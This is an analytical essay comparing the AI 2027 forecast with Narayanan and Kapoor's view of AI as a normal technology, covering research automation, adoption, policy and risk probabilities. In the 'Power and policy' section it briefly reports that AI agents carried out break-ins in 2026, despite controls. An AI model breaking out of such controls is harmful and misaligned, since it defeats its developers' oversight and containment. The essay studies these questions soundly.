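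So far, AI has sped up AI research much less than the scenario predicted. The AI 2027 team estimated that events overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held from April 2025 onwards, strong AGI would slip from 2027 to between December 2027 and May 2029. But the blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the team's own estimate, AI's boost to AI software research was only 17% of what the team had predicted for that point. This shortfall matters more than the overall pace because the scenario depends on research accelerating.

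In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of research unaided. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders scored the papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests and spent less than half of their model budget. Repeating one experiment with an OpenAI model gave similar results.

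This supports Narayanan and Kapoor only modestly. The surveyed collaborators already expected failure, giving a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. None of the AI 2027 team took part in the survey, so the rejections don't show which team predicts better. The graders knew that AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor helped run the study, and their paper discloses that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No one knows how much AI progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising measurable scores, agents could speed it up greatly without writing a good paper.

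Newer models may also have better judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. But designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them is a narrower job than producing a publishable paper.

The AI companies' own evidence is mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, The News International reported that the lab's chief had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Better measurements would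 help, since *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering, the part of AI R&D that Kirgis and colleagues' agents could already do.

### Adoption

The two teams disagree about how people use AI today as well as how they will use it in future. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Other uses included mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by recording what one representative group of doctors uses AI for, and how often.

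Slow adoption in hospitals would hardly change the AI 2027 team's forecast, because the team thinks the boldest users matter most. Adoption inside AI companies is a better candidate for a crux, because these companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products.

In programming, a large gain at one stage can shrink by the next. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that writing code is only one step towards a useful product. But the AI 2027 team had also agreed that partial automation moves the bottleneck elsewhere, so the gap would count against their forecast only if it persisted once AI could do the whole process. A commenter on Second Thoughts thought businesses' difficulties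 in using AI mattered little compared with AI companies' rapid revenue growth. Revenue is evidence that customers value AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record partly supports both teams. In 2021 he published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a point he conceded. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's capabilities are easier to forecast than its effects.

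### Power and policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent catastrophe by limiting AI's *power*, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They also argue that a system that misreads instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would first fail in less important jobs, and companies would shut it down and redesign it.

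The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 test this part of their argument. Developers caught the behaviour before it caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for a time, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They could also blame ordinary security mistakes, such as connecting a test to the internet. The AI 2027 team could reply that controls had failed against systems well short of strong AGI. Evidence that could separate the two views is whether such break-ins become rarer as developers fix their mistakes or more common as models improve.

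Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two abilities that could bring it power: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. If AI levels off at about this level, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If AI keeps improving at a similar rate, their prediction about forecasting will fail.

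The main policy disagreement is over *nonproliferation*, or limiting how many people or organisations can have powerful AI. It might help governments control a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few defences that could fail. They prefer *resilience*, or preparing society to withstand harm from many sources. They admit that some resilience policies, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

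A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that if governments don't invest heavily in resilience, they will be forced into extraordinary measures, the kind of restrictions that the normal-technology side opposes. Both teams can therefore track spending on resilience.

### Finding cruxes without a probability

When they reviewed Carlsmith's argument, Kokotajlo put the probability of catastrophe at 65% and Lifland put it at 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that no past events are similar enough to base an estimate on, and that nobody has a reliable model for calculating the risk, like the ones astronomers have for asteroids. That leaves personal judgment, and they don't think a forecaster's track record can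 show whose judgment to trust about very rare events.

To illustrate the last point, they imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect one scores better under a common scoring rule. If they answer the same questions, it would still take around 100,000. So a government can't use someone's good record on ordinary questions to determine whether their 1% should have been one in a million.

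Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, because the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled it out. But the 2% estimate was useful while the answer was unknown. Their stronger objection is that the AI figures have no comparable basis. They add that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

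A government still has to choose a policy, and the choice can imply a probability. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%, so a government that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the risk is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor can reject the restriction without assuming a low risk, because they think such restrictions would probably *increase* the risk. However, as the first commenter on their essay pointed out, uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, so it should also make them less confident that restrictions would increase the risk. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they make forecasters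 accountable.

Asking what would change the policies a person supports is a way to look for cruxes without settling this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor have already given one answer. Metaculus users put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that figure under Metaculus's definition of parity, which is based on performance on graduate exams. If they thought AI was that likely to match people in a fuller sense by then, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. So the arrival date of such AI is a crux for their policy, even though they give no probability of extinction.

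Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar concession in the joint text, where they accepted that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. A survey that asked only for p(doom) would have recorded no answer from them and missed both concessions. Each team also questioned the other's terms, which revealed that "adoption" could mean having access to AI or relying on it for serious work. But the joint text doesn't specify how much faster AI research must become, or how quickly AI must spread, before either team should change its mind. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and doubt that people would necessarily know they had built it, even afterwards, so it may be hard to hold them to their concession.

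The teams ended by promising to develop measurements that would distinguish their two futures. For each measurement, they could state the likelihood ratio of a given result without revealing, or even having, a probability of catastrophe. For example, if both teams agreed that a doubling of research speed by 2028 was five times as likely under the AI 2027 view, and the doubling happened, an onlooker who started at even odds between the two views should move to 83% for AI 2027.
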